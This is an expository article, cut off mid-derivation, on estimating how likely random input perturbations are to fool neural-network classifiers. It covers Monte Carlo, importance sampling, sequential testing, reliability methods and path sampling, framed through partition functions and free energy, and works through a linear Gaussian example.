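# Estimating the Probability of Adversarial Success with Monte Carlo, Path Sampling and Free-Energy Methods

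## From attack success to a partition function

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when its input changes slightly. The subject became well known through image classifiers, which can mislabel an image they had labeled correctly after a change too small for a person to notice. Most researchers study whether such a change exists, or how bad the worst one is. A smaller group studies how probable failure is when the change is drawn at random from a stated distribution. That probability is an integral that is often tiny and has no formula, so researchers estimate it from random draws, which is called Monte Carlo. Several of the best methods come from statistical physics, where the same kind of integral is called a partition function and its logarithm gives a free energy.

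### One classifier and one image

A network that classifies photographs outputs a number, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. We then apply a random change x to the photograph, for instance by shifting each pixel by an independent uniform amount of at most 0.03, where black is 0 and white is 1. The distribution of x is called the perturbation distribution, μ.

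A score s(x) records how close the change comes to fooling the network:

s(x) = (largest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the right class)

If s is zero or more, some wrong class has caught up with the right one and the perturbation has succeeded. If s is −2, the right class still leads by two. The success probability p is the chance that one draw from μ succeeds:

p = P(s(x) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} μ(x) dx

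The symbol 1{…} equals one where the condition holds and zero elsewhere, so the integral is the share of μ that lies on successful perturbations. "Success" here means success for the attacker, but many papers call the same number the probability of failure.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed this integral as a measure of robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The measure also applies beyond images. One of their examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft, with a score that reaches zero when the network violates a safety property. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the same integral and logit margin, and calls 1 − p the classifier's probabilistic robustness.

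Webb and colleagues were reacting against formal verification, which tries to prove that no successful perturbation exists. Such a proof takes a great deal of computation for large networks, and a failed attempt shows only that a counterexample exists, not how common counterexamples are. A verified network has p = 0, and a network with p = 0 has no successful perturbations except possibly a set with no volume, such as isolated points.

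Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the field by the question asked. Does a successful perturbation exist within a given distance? How far out can one go before meeting one? Which perturbation within the distance gives the highest loss? Or, what is the probability of hitting one at random? Only the last question needs a distribution, and its answer is only as meaningful as the distribution. (Whether a random draw is a fair model of somebody who is trying to break the system is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

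### Average loss, worst loss and p

The two customary measures both use the loss, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. One is the average loss under random noise. The other is the loss at the worst perturbation an attack algorithm can find, usually by following the gradient of the loss uphill. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues report both for networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST. An ordinary network had an average loss of 0.043 under noise and 11.649 under attack. A network trained on attacked images had 0.039 and 0.270. The two networks' losses are nearly equal under noise but differ by a factor of more than forty under attack.

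The success probability can also differ greatly from the result of an attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 229 models, including an ordinary mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For this network, uniform noise of radius 0.03 left 97.64% of correct predictions intact, but a 20-step gradient attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The noise figure counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise, but these were about 95% of the total, so the difference in counting explains very little of the gap.

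That 97.64% is an average over images, which vary widely. In the same benchmark, about 90% of the images had a success probability of 1% or less, while about 5% had one above 10%, so that 5% must account for nearly half of all successes, and possibly more. From here on, p therefore refers to a single input. It also refers to a single μ, because widening the noise from radius 0.03 to 0.12 raised the same network's average success probability from about 2% to 53%.

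An attack and a random draw can disagree so badly because of geometry, and a linear model is enough to show it. Let x be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, let u be a fixed vector of length one, and set

s(x) = u·x − τ

for some threshold τ. The product u·x is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers whose squared weights add up to one, so it is itself standard normal, whatever the dimension. Hence

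p = P(u·x ≥ τ) = Φ(−τ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At τ ≈ 4.753 the success probability is one in a million. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, test their estimators on this model because the right answer is known in advance, and it will serve as the running example.

An attacker who knows u needs a perturbation of length 4.753, pointing straight along u. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, a random draw has a length of about 28. That is nearly six times the length the attacker needs, but the draw still fails 999,999 times in a million because hardly any of its length lies along u. Real networks behave somewhat like this. Tit and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which an adversarial change is smaller than a random change that does the same damage by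 a factor of order √d.

Assuming Gaussian noise loses little generality. Tit and colleagues draw a standard Gaussian vector and then map it to the noise needed for the test. For example, replacing each coordinate xᵢ with r(2Φ(xᵢ) − 1) gives uniform noise of radius r. The score then becomes a function of the Gaussian vector, and p stays the same.

### Partition functions and free energy

An unnormalised density is a non-negative function whose total mass need not be one. The integrand above, 1{s(x) ≥ 0} μ(x), is an example. It equals μ on the successful perturbations and zero elsewhere, and its total mass is p. Dividing it by p gives the probability distribution of a perturbation given that it succeeds. So p is a normalising constant, also called a partition function and written Z.

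The name comes from physics. A physical system at temperature T occupies state x with probability exp(−E(x)/T)/Z, where E(x) is the energy of the state and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Low-energy states are more probable. As Neal (2011) points out in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, any density can be written in this form by setting T = 1 and defining the energy as minus the logarithm of the density, even if the density doesn't describe a physical system.

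Free energy expresses Z on a logarithmic scale. Neal (2005), in *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling*, defines it as −log(Z)/β, where β is the inverse temperature 1/T. With the temperature fixed at one, this is −log Z. A probability of one in a million becomes a free energy of 13.8, one in a trillion becomes 27.6, and factors that multiply in Z become terms that add. Free energy depends on both how low the energies are and how many states have them, so a vast number of states with middling energies can outweigh a few with very low energies.

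Usually only differences in free energy matter. Multiplying an unnormalised density by ten makes Z ten times larger without changing the distribution it describes, but the ratio of two partition functions does not change when both densities are multiplied by ten. *A survey of probabilistic generative frameworks for molecular simulations* (2024) makes the same point for molecules, where the free energy of a target state is meaningful only relative to a reference state. Robustness testing has an unusually convenient reference, μ, whose partition function is exactly one, so the free-energy difference yields a probability.

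Two partition functions recur in this field. Rice and colleagues build theirs from the loss ℓ(x):

z(q) = E[ℓ(x)^q]

where the average runs over x drawn from μ and q is a number that the tester chooses. It is the total mass of the unnormalised density ℓ(x)^q μ(x). Its q-th root, z(q)^(1/q), is the q-norm robustness. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate the average more and more, and in the limit q = ∞ only the worst case counts, provided the loss is smooth. Rice and colleagues argue that what people want from robustness probably lies somewhere between the ends of this scale. Their reason is that worst-case loss can hang on regions of practically no volume, while average loss can miss small regions that matter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a similar complaint about training methods, calling the average-case approach brittle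 and the worst-case approach conservative. To estimate z(q) at high q, Rice and colleagues use path sampling, which averages the logarithm of the loss along a path that starts at μ.

The other partition function leads directly to p. Let V be the margin still missing, V(x) = max(0, −s(x)), so that V is zero for every successful perturbation and positive for every other. Tit and colleagues reweight μ by exp(−βV) and obtain

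Z(β) = E[exp(−βV(x))]

where the average is again over μ. The reweighted distribution, exp(−βV(x)) μ(x)/Z(β), is the tempered distribution at inverse temperature β. At β = 0 the weight equals one everywhere, the tempered distribution is μ itself, and Z(0) = 1. As β grows, perturbations with a missing margin lose weight, the ones furthest from success fastest. In the limit only the successful perturbations keep any weight, each with a weight of one, so Z(∞) = p. Put together:

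−log p = [−log Z(∞)] − [−log Z(0)]

and the logarithm of a success probability turns out to be a difference between two free energies. It is also exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, of the successful perturbations from μ. For one in a million this comes to about 20 bits, the information in 20 coin flips.

The smooth weight has a slope that a sampler can follow toward success. The indicator 1{s ≥ 0} already gives p, but it is flat on both sides of its jump, so it doesn't show which direction leads to success. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the same exponential weight for this reason, to estimate how often simulated vehicles and rockets fail.

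For the linear example Z(β) has a closed form, because only the coordinate y = u·x matters and it is standard normal:

Z(β) = Φ(−τ) + exp(β²/2 − βτ) Φ(τ − β)

The leading term is p. The other is the weight that unsuccessful perturbations still carry. With τ ≈ 4.753 the formula gives these values:

| β | Z(β) | Free energy, −log Z(β) | Share of successes in the tempered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
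| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.0142 | 4.25 | 0.007% |
| 2 | 0.00055 | 7.51 | 0.18% |
| 5 | 0.0000061 | 12.00 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.0000013 | 13.54 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.0000011 | 13.71 | 90% |
| ∞ | 0.000001 | 13.82 | 100% |

The free energy rises quickly at first, reaching 12.0 of its final 13.8 units by β = 5. At that point, roughly one tempered draw in six succeeds, compared with one in a million under μ. The remaining free energy accumulates slowly because, for large β, Z − p shrinks only about as fast as 1/β.

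### How the two are related

Since ℓ^q = exp(q log ℓ), the loss-based partition function has the same form as the margin-based one, with q in place of β and −log ℓ in place of V. With the loss ℓ = exp(−V), which equals one for every successful attack and falls towards zero as the missing margin grows, z(q) and Z(β) are the same function. They differ in practice because an ordinary loss keeps rising after the label has flipped, so z(q) depends on how badly the model fails, while V is zero for every failure, so Z(β) depends only on how often the model fails as β grows large.

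The zero-one loss is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one, so it doesn't measure depth. Raising one or zero to a positive power changes nothing, so z(q) = p for every positive q. The q-norm is then p^(1/q). For a one-in-a-million p, this is 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100, and it approaches one as q grows. The limit is one for any positive p, so it shows only that the probability of success is not zero.

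For other losses Markov's inequality gives a bound. Wherever the loss is at least some level c > 0, the ratio (ℓ/c)^q is at least one; everywhere else it is at least zero. It is therefore never smaller than the indicator 1{ℓ ≥ c}, and averaging both over μ gives

P(ℓ ≥ c) ≤ z(q)/c^q = (q-norm / c)^q

To turn this into a bound on p, we need a level c that every success reaches. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has such a level. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. When a wrong class is at least as probable as the right one, the right class has a probability of at most one half, so every success has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. The main theorem of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir is this bound at q = 1. They write it with a divergence and a normalising constant, but those terms combine into the average loss under μ, scaled by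 a constant. The theorem divides this scaled average by the lowest scaled loss found on any success.

The linear example shows how tight the bound is. With the exponential loss ℓ = exp(s), which reaches c = 1 exactly when the perturbation succeeds, z(q) = exp(q²/2 − qτ). At q = 1, the average case, the bound on p is 0.014, which is fourteen thousand times too high. The bound is tightest at q = τ, where it is 0.000012, about twelve times too high. Above q = 2τ, or about 9.5, it exceeds one and is uninformative. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence about rare failures. A very high q doesn't help either, because the q-norm grows without limit when the loss is unbounded and the noise is Gaussian. Rice and colleagues note the same problem with worst-case loss under Gaussian noise, where the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far away. Capping the loss at one turns z(q) into Z(β) and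 the bound into p ≤ Z(β), which holds at every β and tightens with each row down the table.

### Drawing from a tempered distribution

For a neural network, the partition function has no closed form. Most estimators that work around this need samples from tempered distributions or similar ones, and there is no direct method for drawing them. However, a program can evaluate exp(−βV(x)) μ(x) at any given point with one model call, meaning one evaluation of the tested network. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs only this evaluation to work.

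A Markov chain is a sequence of points in which each is a random modification of the one before. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) explains that for a chain to be useful, its random step must preserve the target distribution. This means that if a large collection of points follows the target and every point takes one step, the collection still follows the target afterwards. If run for long enough, such a chain visits each region in proportion to its probability, wherever it started. This can take a very long time, and a finite run is not guaranteed to reach every region that matters.

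The Metropolis rule turns almost any random step into one that preserves the target. From the current point x, propose a nearby point x′, say by adding a little Gaussian noise. Accept the proposal with probability

min(1, [exp(−βV(x′)) μ(x′)] / [exp(−βV(x)) μ(x)])

and otherwise stay at x, counting it once more. Z(β) would appear above and below the line, so it cancels, and this is how one can sample from a distribution without knowing its normalising constant. The rule works because it balances traffic: between any two points, moves in one direction are exactly as frequent as moves in the other once the chain follows the target. (This form assumes that a proposal from x to x′ is as likely as the reverse.)

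Random-walk proposals do badly in high dimension. A Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions keeps nearly all its probability in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 from the centre. Most directions lead out of the shell, so long steps end in rejection, and short ones make the chain creep. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients to travel further. It treats x as the position of a particle and gives the particle a random momentum m, with one standard normal number per coordinate. The potential energy is minus the logarithm of the target density, which for Gaussian μ, leaving out a constant, is

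U(x) = βV(x) + |x|²/2

and the total energy is H = U(x) + |m|²/2. The particle then slides over the landscape U in small time steps of size h. One leapfrog step consists of three updates:

1. m ← m − (h/2) ∇U(x)
2. x ← x + h m
3. m ← m − (h/2) ∇U(x), with the gradient taken at the new x

After several such steps, the Metropolis rule accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). A perfect simulation would conserve H, so every proposal would be accepted; the rule corrects for the error introduced by finite steps. Neal shows that the leapfrog step is reversible and preserves volume exactly, which is why the acceptance rule needs no further correction. Each iteration draws a new momentum because otherwise the particle could never rise above its starting energy.

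In the linear example with β = 4 and h = 0.5, we can work out one step by hand for the coordinate y = u·x, starting at y = 0 with zero momentum. Below the threshold, the slope of U along u is y − β, which is −4 at the start. The opening half-step raises the momentum to 1, the position moves to 0.5, and the closing half-step, with a slope of −3.5, raises the momentum to 1.875. H falls from 19.01 to 18.90, so acceptance is certain if we consider only this coordinate. The particle has started to move towards success using the gradient of the score, without u being supplied to the sampler.

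HMC needs a continuous x and a score with a gradient. For changes to text, or image changes that a program cannot differentiate, random-walk Metropolis is still an option. If the noise has hard limits, HMC also needs a way to handle the boundary. Rice and colleagues bounce the particle off it by mirroring its position and reversing its momentum, whereas Tit and colleagues use a Gaussian mapping that removes the boundary. Gradients also take computing time. Tit and colleagues count each one as two model calls, so a trajectory of ten leapfrog steps uses about as many calls as twenty plain random draws.

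## Plain and reweighted random sampling

Plain Monte Carlo needs neither gradients nor Markov chains. The tester draws N independent perturbations x₁, …, x_N from μ, runs the model on each one, and reports the share that succeed:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0}

This estimate is correct on average for any model and any μ, but it takes many draws when p is small.

### The cost of a small probability

Each draw contributes a one with probability p and a zero otherwise. Squaring a one or a zero changes nothing, so the mean square is also p, and the variance of a single draw is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. Dividing by p² then gives the relative variance:

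Var(p̂)/p² = (1 − p)/(pN)

The square root of this is the typical relative error. For small p it is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of successes, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 successes. At p = 10⁻⁶ that requires 10⁸ draws. A machine that makes a thousand model calls a second would need 28 hours for one input, and at p = 10⁻⁹ it would need more than three years.

The 10% here is one standard deviation. To land within 10% of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 3.8 × 10⁸ draws if the errors follow a normal curve. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious condition that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors and requires 2 × 10⁹ draws. The problem is worse in physical testing. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives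 the accident rate of human drivers as around 1.5 per 10⁸ miles. Measuring that rate with a standard deviation of 10% would take nearly seven billion miles of driving.

The formula does not include the dimension of x or the structure of the model, so a classifier with 150,000 input values needs no more draws than one with ten, provided p is the same. With most of the more sophisticated methods, the number of draws depends to some degree on dimension or model structure.

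With too few draws, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. For example, with 10⁵ draws and a true probability of p = 10⁻⁶, about 90% of runs contain no successes and give an estimate of zero, while the rest give at least 10⁻⁵, ten times the true value.

A run without any success still gives an upper bound. The chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

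p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −log 0.05 is 2.996. Any larger p would have produced at least one success with more than 95% probability. A thousand clean draws therefore bound p at 0.003, and a bound of 10⁻⁶ takes three million. The tester can't count on a clean run, though. If p really is 10⁻⁶, three million draws contain three successes on average and come out clean only 5% of the time. If p is 10⁻⁷, they come out clean 74% of the time.

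### Testing against a tolerance

Often the question is only whether p exceeds some tolerance. A sequential test evaluates the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough to decide, so it needs fewer draws when p is far from the tolerance.

In Abraham Wald's version from the 1940s, the tester chooses a tolerable and an intolerable value of p, say 0.001 and 0.002, and an acceptable chance of error either way, say 5%. The test keeps a running total, the logarithm of the ratio of the results' probability if p = 0.002 to their probability if p = 0.001. Each success adds log(0.002/0.001) = 0.693, and each failed perturbation subtracts about 0.001. Sampling stops with the verdict "intolerable" when the total rises above log 19 = 2.94, and with "tolerable" when it drops below −2.94.

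A model with p = 0.1 reaches the upper limit after about 50 draws, and one that never fails reaches the lower limit after 2,940. If p is exactly 0.001, the test takes about 8,600 draws on average, compared with about 15,700 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Either verdict is acceptable if p is between 0.001 and 0.002.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that applies sequential testing to neural networks. The tester sets a tolerance, a margin and a permitted chance of error, and the tool samples until it can decide whether p is below the tolerance or above the tolerance plus the margin. It tries easier comparisons before the tight one, which saves draws when p is far from the tolerance. The number of draws sequential testing needs still scales as 1/p. To distinguish p = 10⁻⁶ from p = 2 × 10⁻⁶, Wald's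 test needs nearly three million clean draws before it can pass a model.

### Plain sampling and the q-norm

Plain sampling can also estimate the other partition function, z(q) = E[ℓ(x)^q], by averaging ℓ(xᵢ)^q over the draws. Call this average ẑ. It has the right mean, but the q-norm is z^(1/q), and taking the root introduces a bias. For q above one, the root is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average:

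E[ẑ^(1/q)] ≤ (E[ẑ])^(1/q) = z(q)^(1/q)

For example, if q = 2 and ẑ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the true norm is 1 but the average estimate is 0.71, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

A larger problem at high q is that one draw decides almost everything. Let M be the largest loss in the sample. The sum of the N terms is at least M^q and at most N·M^q, so

M · N^(−1/q) ≤ ẑ^(1/q) ≤ M

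With a thousand draws and q = 100, the lower limit is 0.93M, so the other 999 losses can move the result by at most 7%. The tester is then running a random search for the worst perturbation, which is a very weak attack.

In the linear example with ℓ = exp(s), the relative variance of ẑ is exactly (exp(q²) − 1)/N, because z(q) = exp(q²/2 − qτ) and so z(2q)/z(q)² = exp(q²). Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 172 draws at q = 1, about 810,000 at q = 3 and seven trillion at q = 5. At q = 10 the true q-norm is 1.28, but a typical run of a million draws gives about 0.3. The estimate depends on points near u·x = 10, and draws from μ almost never land there. Rice and colleagues therefore used path sampling for high q.

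### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws from another density h, chosen so that successes are common, and corrects for the change with weights. Multiply and divide the integral for p by h:

p = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} [μ(x)/h(x)] h(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over h. So draw x₁, …, x_N from h, give each the weight w(x) = μ(x)/h(x), and compute

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0} w(xᵢ)

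A perturbation that h produces a thousand times as often as μ gets a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased as long as h is positive at every successful perturbation that μ can produce.

For the variance, we need the mean square of one term, ∫ 1{s ≥ 0} w² h dx. Since w·h = μ, this equals ∫ 1{s ≥ 0} w μ dx, which is p times the average weight of a success drawn from μ. Subtracting p² and dividing by p² and N gives

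Var(p̂)/p² = (1/N) · ( E_μ[w | success]/p − 1 )

Plain sampling has w = 1 everywhere, which recovers (1 − p)/(pN). To do better, h must make the weights of successes small, ideally close to p. If every success has weight exactly p, the variance is zero and a single draw gives the answer. The density h* = 1{s ≥ 0} μ/p, which is the distribution of perturbations given success, achieves this. As Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025) point out in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, we cannot use h* directly because its normalising constant is p, the probability we want to estimate.

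In the linear example, a good h is easy to find. The nearest successful perturbation to the origin is τu, with τ ≈ 4.753. Move the centre of the Gaussian there and leave its width alone, so that h = N(τu, I). Half of all draws now succeed. The weights are

w(x) = exp(τ²/2 − τ u·x)

which comes to 0.0000124 at the boundary and falls off quickly beyond it. The mean square of one term is exp(τ²) Φ(−2τ) = 6.39 × 10⁻¹², or 6.39 times p². The relative variance is therefore 5.39/N, and a 10% error takes 539 draws instead of 10⁸.

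### Zwanzig's formula

Chemists use the same estimator under the name free-energy perturbation. Let A and B be two systems at temperature one with energies E_A and E_B. Their partition functions are Z_A = ∫ exp(−E_A) dx and Z_B = ∫ exp(−E_B) dx. Robert Zwanzig showed in 1954 how to get the difference in free energy from samples of A alone:

F_B − F_A = −log E_A[ exp(−(E_B − E_A)) ]

The proof takes one line. The average over A is ∫ exp(−(E_B − E_A)) exp(−E_A)/Z_A dx, the two E_A terms cancel, and Z_B/Z_A remains.

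The exponential inside the average is an importance weight. Setting A = μ and the energy difference to βV gives Z(β) = E_μ[exp(−βV)], which becomes plain Monte Carlo as β goes to infinity. Setting A = h and B = μ restricted to successes gives the importance sampling estimator above. By Jensen's inequality again, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so the estimated free-energy difference is too high on average.

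The formula works only if the samples cover the region where B has its mass, and in practice they must cover it often, so it matters which distribution we sample from. Suppose we sample successful perturbations and reweight them to μ to estimate 1/p. Every success has the same density under both unnormalised functions, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 1, with no variance. This estimate is wrong because the samples never include the perturbations that fail, which make up nearly all of μ.

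Sometimes the tester can sample from h without knowing its normalising constant Z_h. Then p = Z_h · E_h[1{s ≥ 0} μ/h̃], where h̃ is the unnormalised density, and the tester must estimate both Z_h and the expectation. Eshra and Papakonstantinou let h̃ be μ times a smooth step that rises near the edge of the failure region. They sample from it with a gradient-free random walk, fit a normalised density to the samples, and estimate Z_h by importance sampling from that density. They designed the method for probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ in a hundred or more dimensions.

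A fast approximate model can also help estimate Z_h. In *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Cheng and Doostan (2025) multiply μ by exp(λ tanh s̃(x)), where s̃ is the fast model's score and λ sets the tilt's strength. They estimate the normalising constant with many runs of the fast model, and run the slower, more accurate model only on perturbations drawn from the tilted density. The tanh keeps the exponent between −λ and λ, which limits the weights. A strong tilt is still risky, because failures that the fast model misses will be sampled rarely and have large weights.

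### Using an attack to find the centre

For a real network, nobody knows τu in advance. Structural engineers have long had the same problem, and they call the point they want the most probable point. In Gaussian coordinates, density falls with distance from the origin, so the most probable failure is the one nearest the origin, x*.

Once they have x*, engineers can estimate p without sampling. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface that touches it at x*:

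p ≈ Φ(−|x*|)

For the linear example this is exact. The second-order method, SORM, also allows for the curvature of the boundary at x*.

Many adversarial attacks already look for the smallest change that makes a network fail. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an attack to locate the vulnerable region and importance sampling to estimate its probability. In the simplest form, the tester takes the point x* from the attack, draws samples from N(x*, I), and gives each success the weight exp(|x*|²/2 − x*·x). The result is an estimate of p, whereas the attack alone gives only a distance. *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), an open-source package from the French company Thales, offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for image classifiers. It can find x* with a Newton search or with attacks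 from a standard library.

Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling density in stages until it resembles h*. They report accurate estimates for various networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also say that the method works only as well as the attack it relies on, and that it can't handle very high-dimensional data such as the full-size photographs in ImageNet.

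In the linear example, the number of draws needed depends heavily on the attack. Suppose the attack returns a point on the boundary that lies a distance r to the side of τu. The sideways shift doesn't help draws succeed, but it multiplies the mean square of the weights by exp(r²). At r = 1 the tester needs about 1,600 draws instead of 539. At r = 2 the tester needs about 35,000, even though the attack's perturbation is only 8% longer than the best one. An error of 0.1 in each of the other 783 coordinates adds up to r = 2.8, which raises the number to 1.6 million. An attacker would hardly care about an extra 8%, so an attack that works well enough for an attacker can be a poor guide for importance sampling.

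Curvature is a separate difficulty, and a better attack doesn't remove it. Change the linear score slightly, to

s(x) = u·x − τ + 0.005 |v|²

where v is the part of x at right angles to u. The boundary now bends towards the origin, but very gently, like a sphere of radius 100. The nearest failure is still τu, and FORM still gives one in a million. The true probability is about 0.2. The reason is that |v|² sums 783 squared coordinates and is close to 783 in nearly every draw, which adds 3.9 to the score. SORM's usual formula multiplies the FORM value by a factor for each curved direction, and here it returns a "probability" of about 190. Importance sampling centred on τu remains unbiased but needs about 800 times as many draws as plain sampling, because typical failures have u·x near 1.4 and the sampler is looking around 4.75.

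In high dimension, the nearest failure and the typical failure can therefore be in different places. How far real classifiers depart from the flat case has to be measured, and Tit and Furon's results suggest that the departure is often manageable on small images. A tester can also check for it with little compute. If FORM gives 10⁻⁶ but a few thousand plain draws produce several successes, FORM's estimate is wrong.

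### Several failure regions

A network can fail in more than one direction. Suppose the perturbation in the linear example also succeeds when u·x ≤ −4. This second failure region has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which raises p to about 33 times its old value. If an attack finds only the old region and the tester samples from N(τu, I), a draw reaches the new region with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. The run then estimates p as one in a million with an apparent error of 10%, and nothing in the sample shows that the estimate is wrong.

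Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this. They place failures on both sides of a one-dimensional Gaussian and centre the sampler on one side. For any practical number of draws, the estimate settles near the probability of that side alone, and the error computed from the sample looks acceptable. The true relative variance, however, grows exponentially as failures become rarer. They warn that the cross-entropy method can fail in the same way. If the attack in our example had found the nearer region instead, the estimate would have been only 3% too low, so missing a distant region causes little error when the nearest one contains most of the failure probability.

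Bai and colleagues get around the problem by finding every region that matters. For Gaussian noise, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find the failure nearest to the centre of μ, and call it a₁.
2. Put a flat surface through a₁ at right angles to the line from the centre, and set aside everything beyond it.
3. Find the nearest failure in what is left, and repeat until no failures remain.

The resulting points a₁, …, a_r are the dominating points. The sampler draws from an equal mixture of r Gaussians, one around each point. Every failure lies beyond one of the flat surfaces, where the weight can't exceed r · exp(−|a₁|²/2) when μ is a standard Gaussian. This bound limits the relative variance. Bai and colleagues prove that the relative variance grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, whereas it grows exponentially for plain sampling.

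The proof requires a piecewise linear model, such as a random forest or a ReLU network. Each search for a nearest failure is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Bai and colleagues compared their sampler with uniform draws over the box containing the failures. As they made failures rarer, the relative error rose from about 2.5 to 10 under their method with a small network, and from 5 to 55 under uniform sampling.

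Their most realistic test was telling gamma rays from cosmic rays in telescope data with ten features per example. A random forest had 53 dominating points for a single input, and a network with two hidden layers of 20 units had 217. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were tight at every noise level they tried.

The method is hard to scale to an image classifier. A network of 40 hidden units already has 217 points in ten dimensions, and a large network on thousands of pixels could have vastly more. The method also uses exact search with mixed-integer programs, a standard technique in formal verification, so it brings back some of the computation that a statistical measure was supposed to avoid.

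Other researchers give up part of the guarantee to reach larger systems. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to recognise failures and adjust it so that, under a geometric condition, the region it marks contains all of them. They then sample from the dominating points of that region, which gives an upper bound on p. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) also uses a neural network to build the sampling density, and reports needing 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling for self-driving tests. Chiron, Genest and colleagues (2023) work on problems with several hundred inputs, using optimisation to search for failure regions and building a sampling density for each in turn.

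A simpler precaution is to keep some draws from μ. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) do this in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. They train a policy by reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. They then draw each disturbance from μ with probability ε, and otherwise from a version of μ shifted towards that sequence. The mixture density is never less than ε times that of μ, so the weight of one disturbance can't exceed 1/ε. Over a sequence of T disturbances the weights multiply, and the limit rises to (1/ε)^T. Choosing between the two distributions once for the whole sequence keeps the limit at 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the sampler then needs at most about ten times as many draws as plain sampling for the same accuracy. The mixture still won't reveal a failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁶ if the shifted distribution misses it, since only a tenth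 of the draws come from μ.

### Weights in high dimension

Importance weights become unreliable in high dimension even when there is one flat failure region and the centre is exactly right. Return to the linear example and suppose that h is 10% too wide in every direction. For independent Gaussian coordinates, the weight is a product with one factor per coordinate, so its mean square is a product too. A coordinate with standard deviation σ instead of 1 contributes

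σ²/√(2σ² − 1)

which is 1.015 at σ = 1.1. That is harmless for one coordinate, but 784 of them multiply to about 160,000. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the product is around 10²⁰, and for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input it has about a thousand digits. Most draws then have weights near zero and a handful decide the estimate.

Shifting only the centre of the Gaussian avoids this problem, because the directions perpendicular to the shift cancel exactly in the weights. More ambitious changes, such as fitting the width or correlations of h to past samples, risk small errors in every coordinate. Tit (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation*, also reports difficulty applying classical reliability methods to the high-dimensional data of deep learning.

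Chemists faced the same collapse with Zwanzig's formula, which converges only when the two systems overlap well. They insert intermediate systems and estimate each small free-energy difference separately. In the Gaussian example, going from σ = 1.1 to σ = 1 in one step gives a relative variance of about 160,000 per draw. With ten steps of 1%, each step has a relative variance of 0.16 per draw, for a total of 1.6. Reaching a 10% error then takes about 1,600 draws in total instead of 16 million, provided the tester can sample from each intermediate distribution.

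## Path sampling from random noise towards the worst case

Adding ten intermediate distributions made the Gaussian example feasible to compute. Path sampling extends this idea to infinitely many distributions. Rice and colleagues use it to estimate the q-norm of a classifier's loss ℓ, which is the q-th root of the average of ℓ^q, for q up to 1,000. Their path consists of the densities proportional to ℓ(x)^t μ(x), where μ is the density of the random noise. At t = 0 the density is μ, and as t rises towards q it concentrates on perturbations with a high loss.

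### From a ratio to a derivative

Take two neighbouring densities on the path, at t and t + h. Zwanzig's formula gives the ratio of their partition functions:

z(t + h)/z(t) = E_t[ℓ(x)^h]

where E_t is an average over perturbations drawn from the density at t. For small h, ℓ^h is close to 1 + h log ℓ, so the logarithm of the ratio is close to h E_t[log ℓ]. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

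d/dt log z(t) = E_t[log ℓ(x)]

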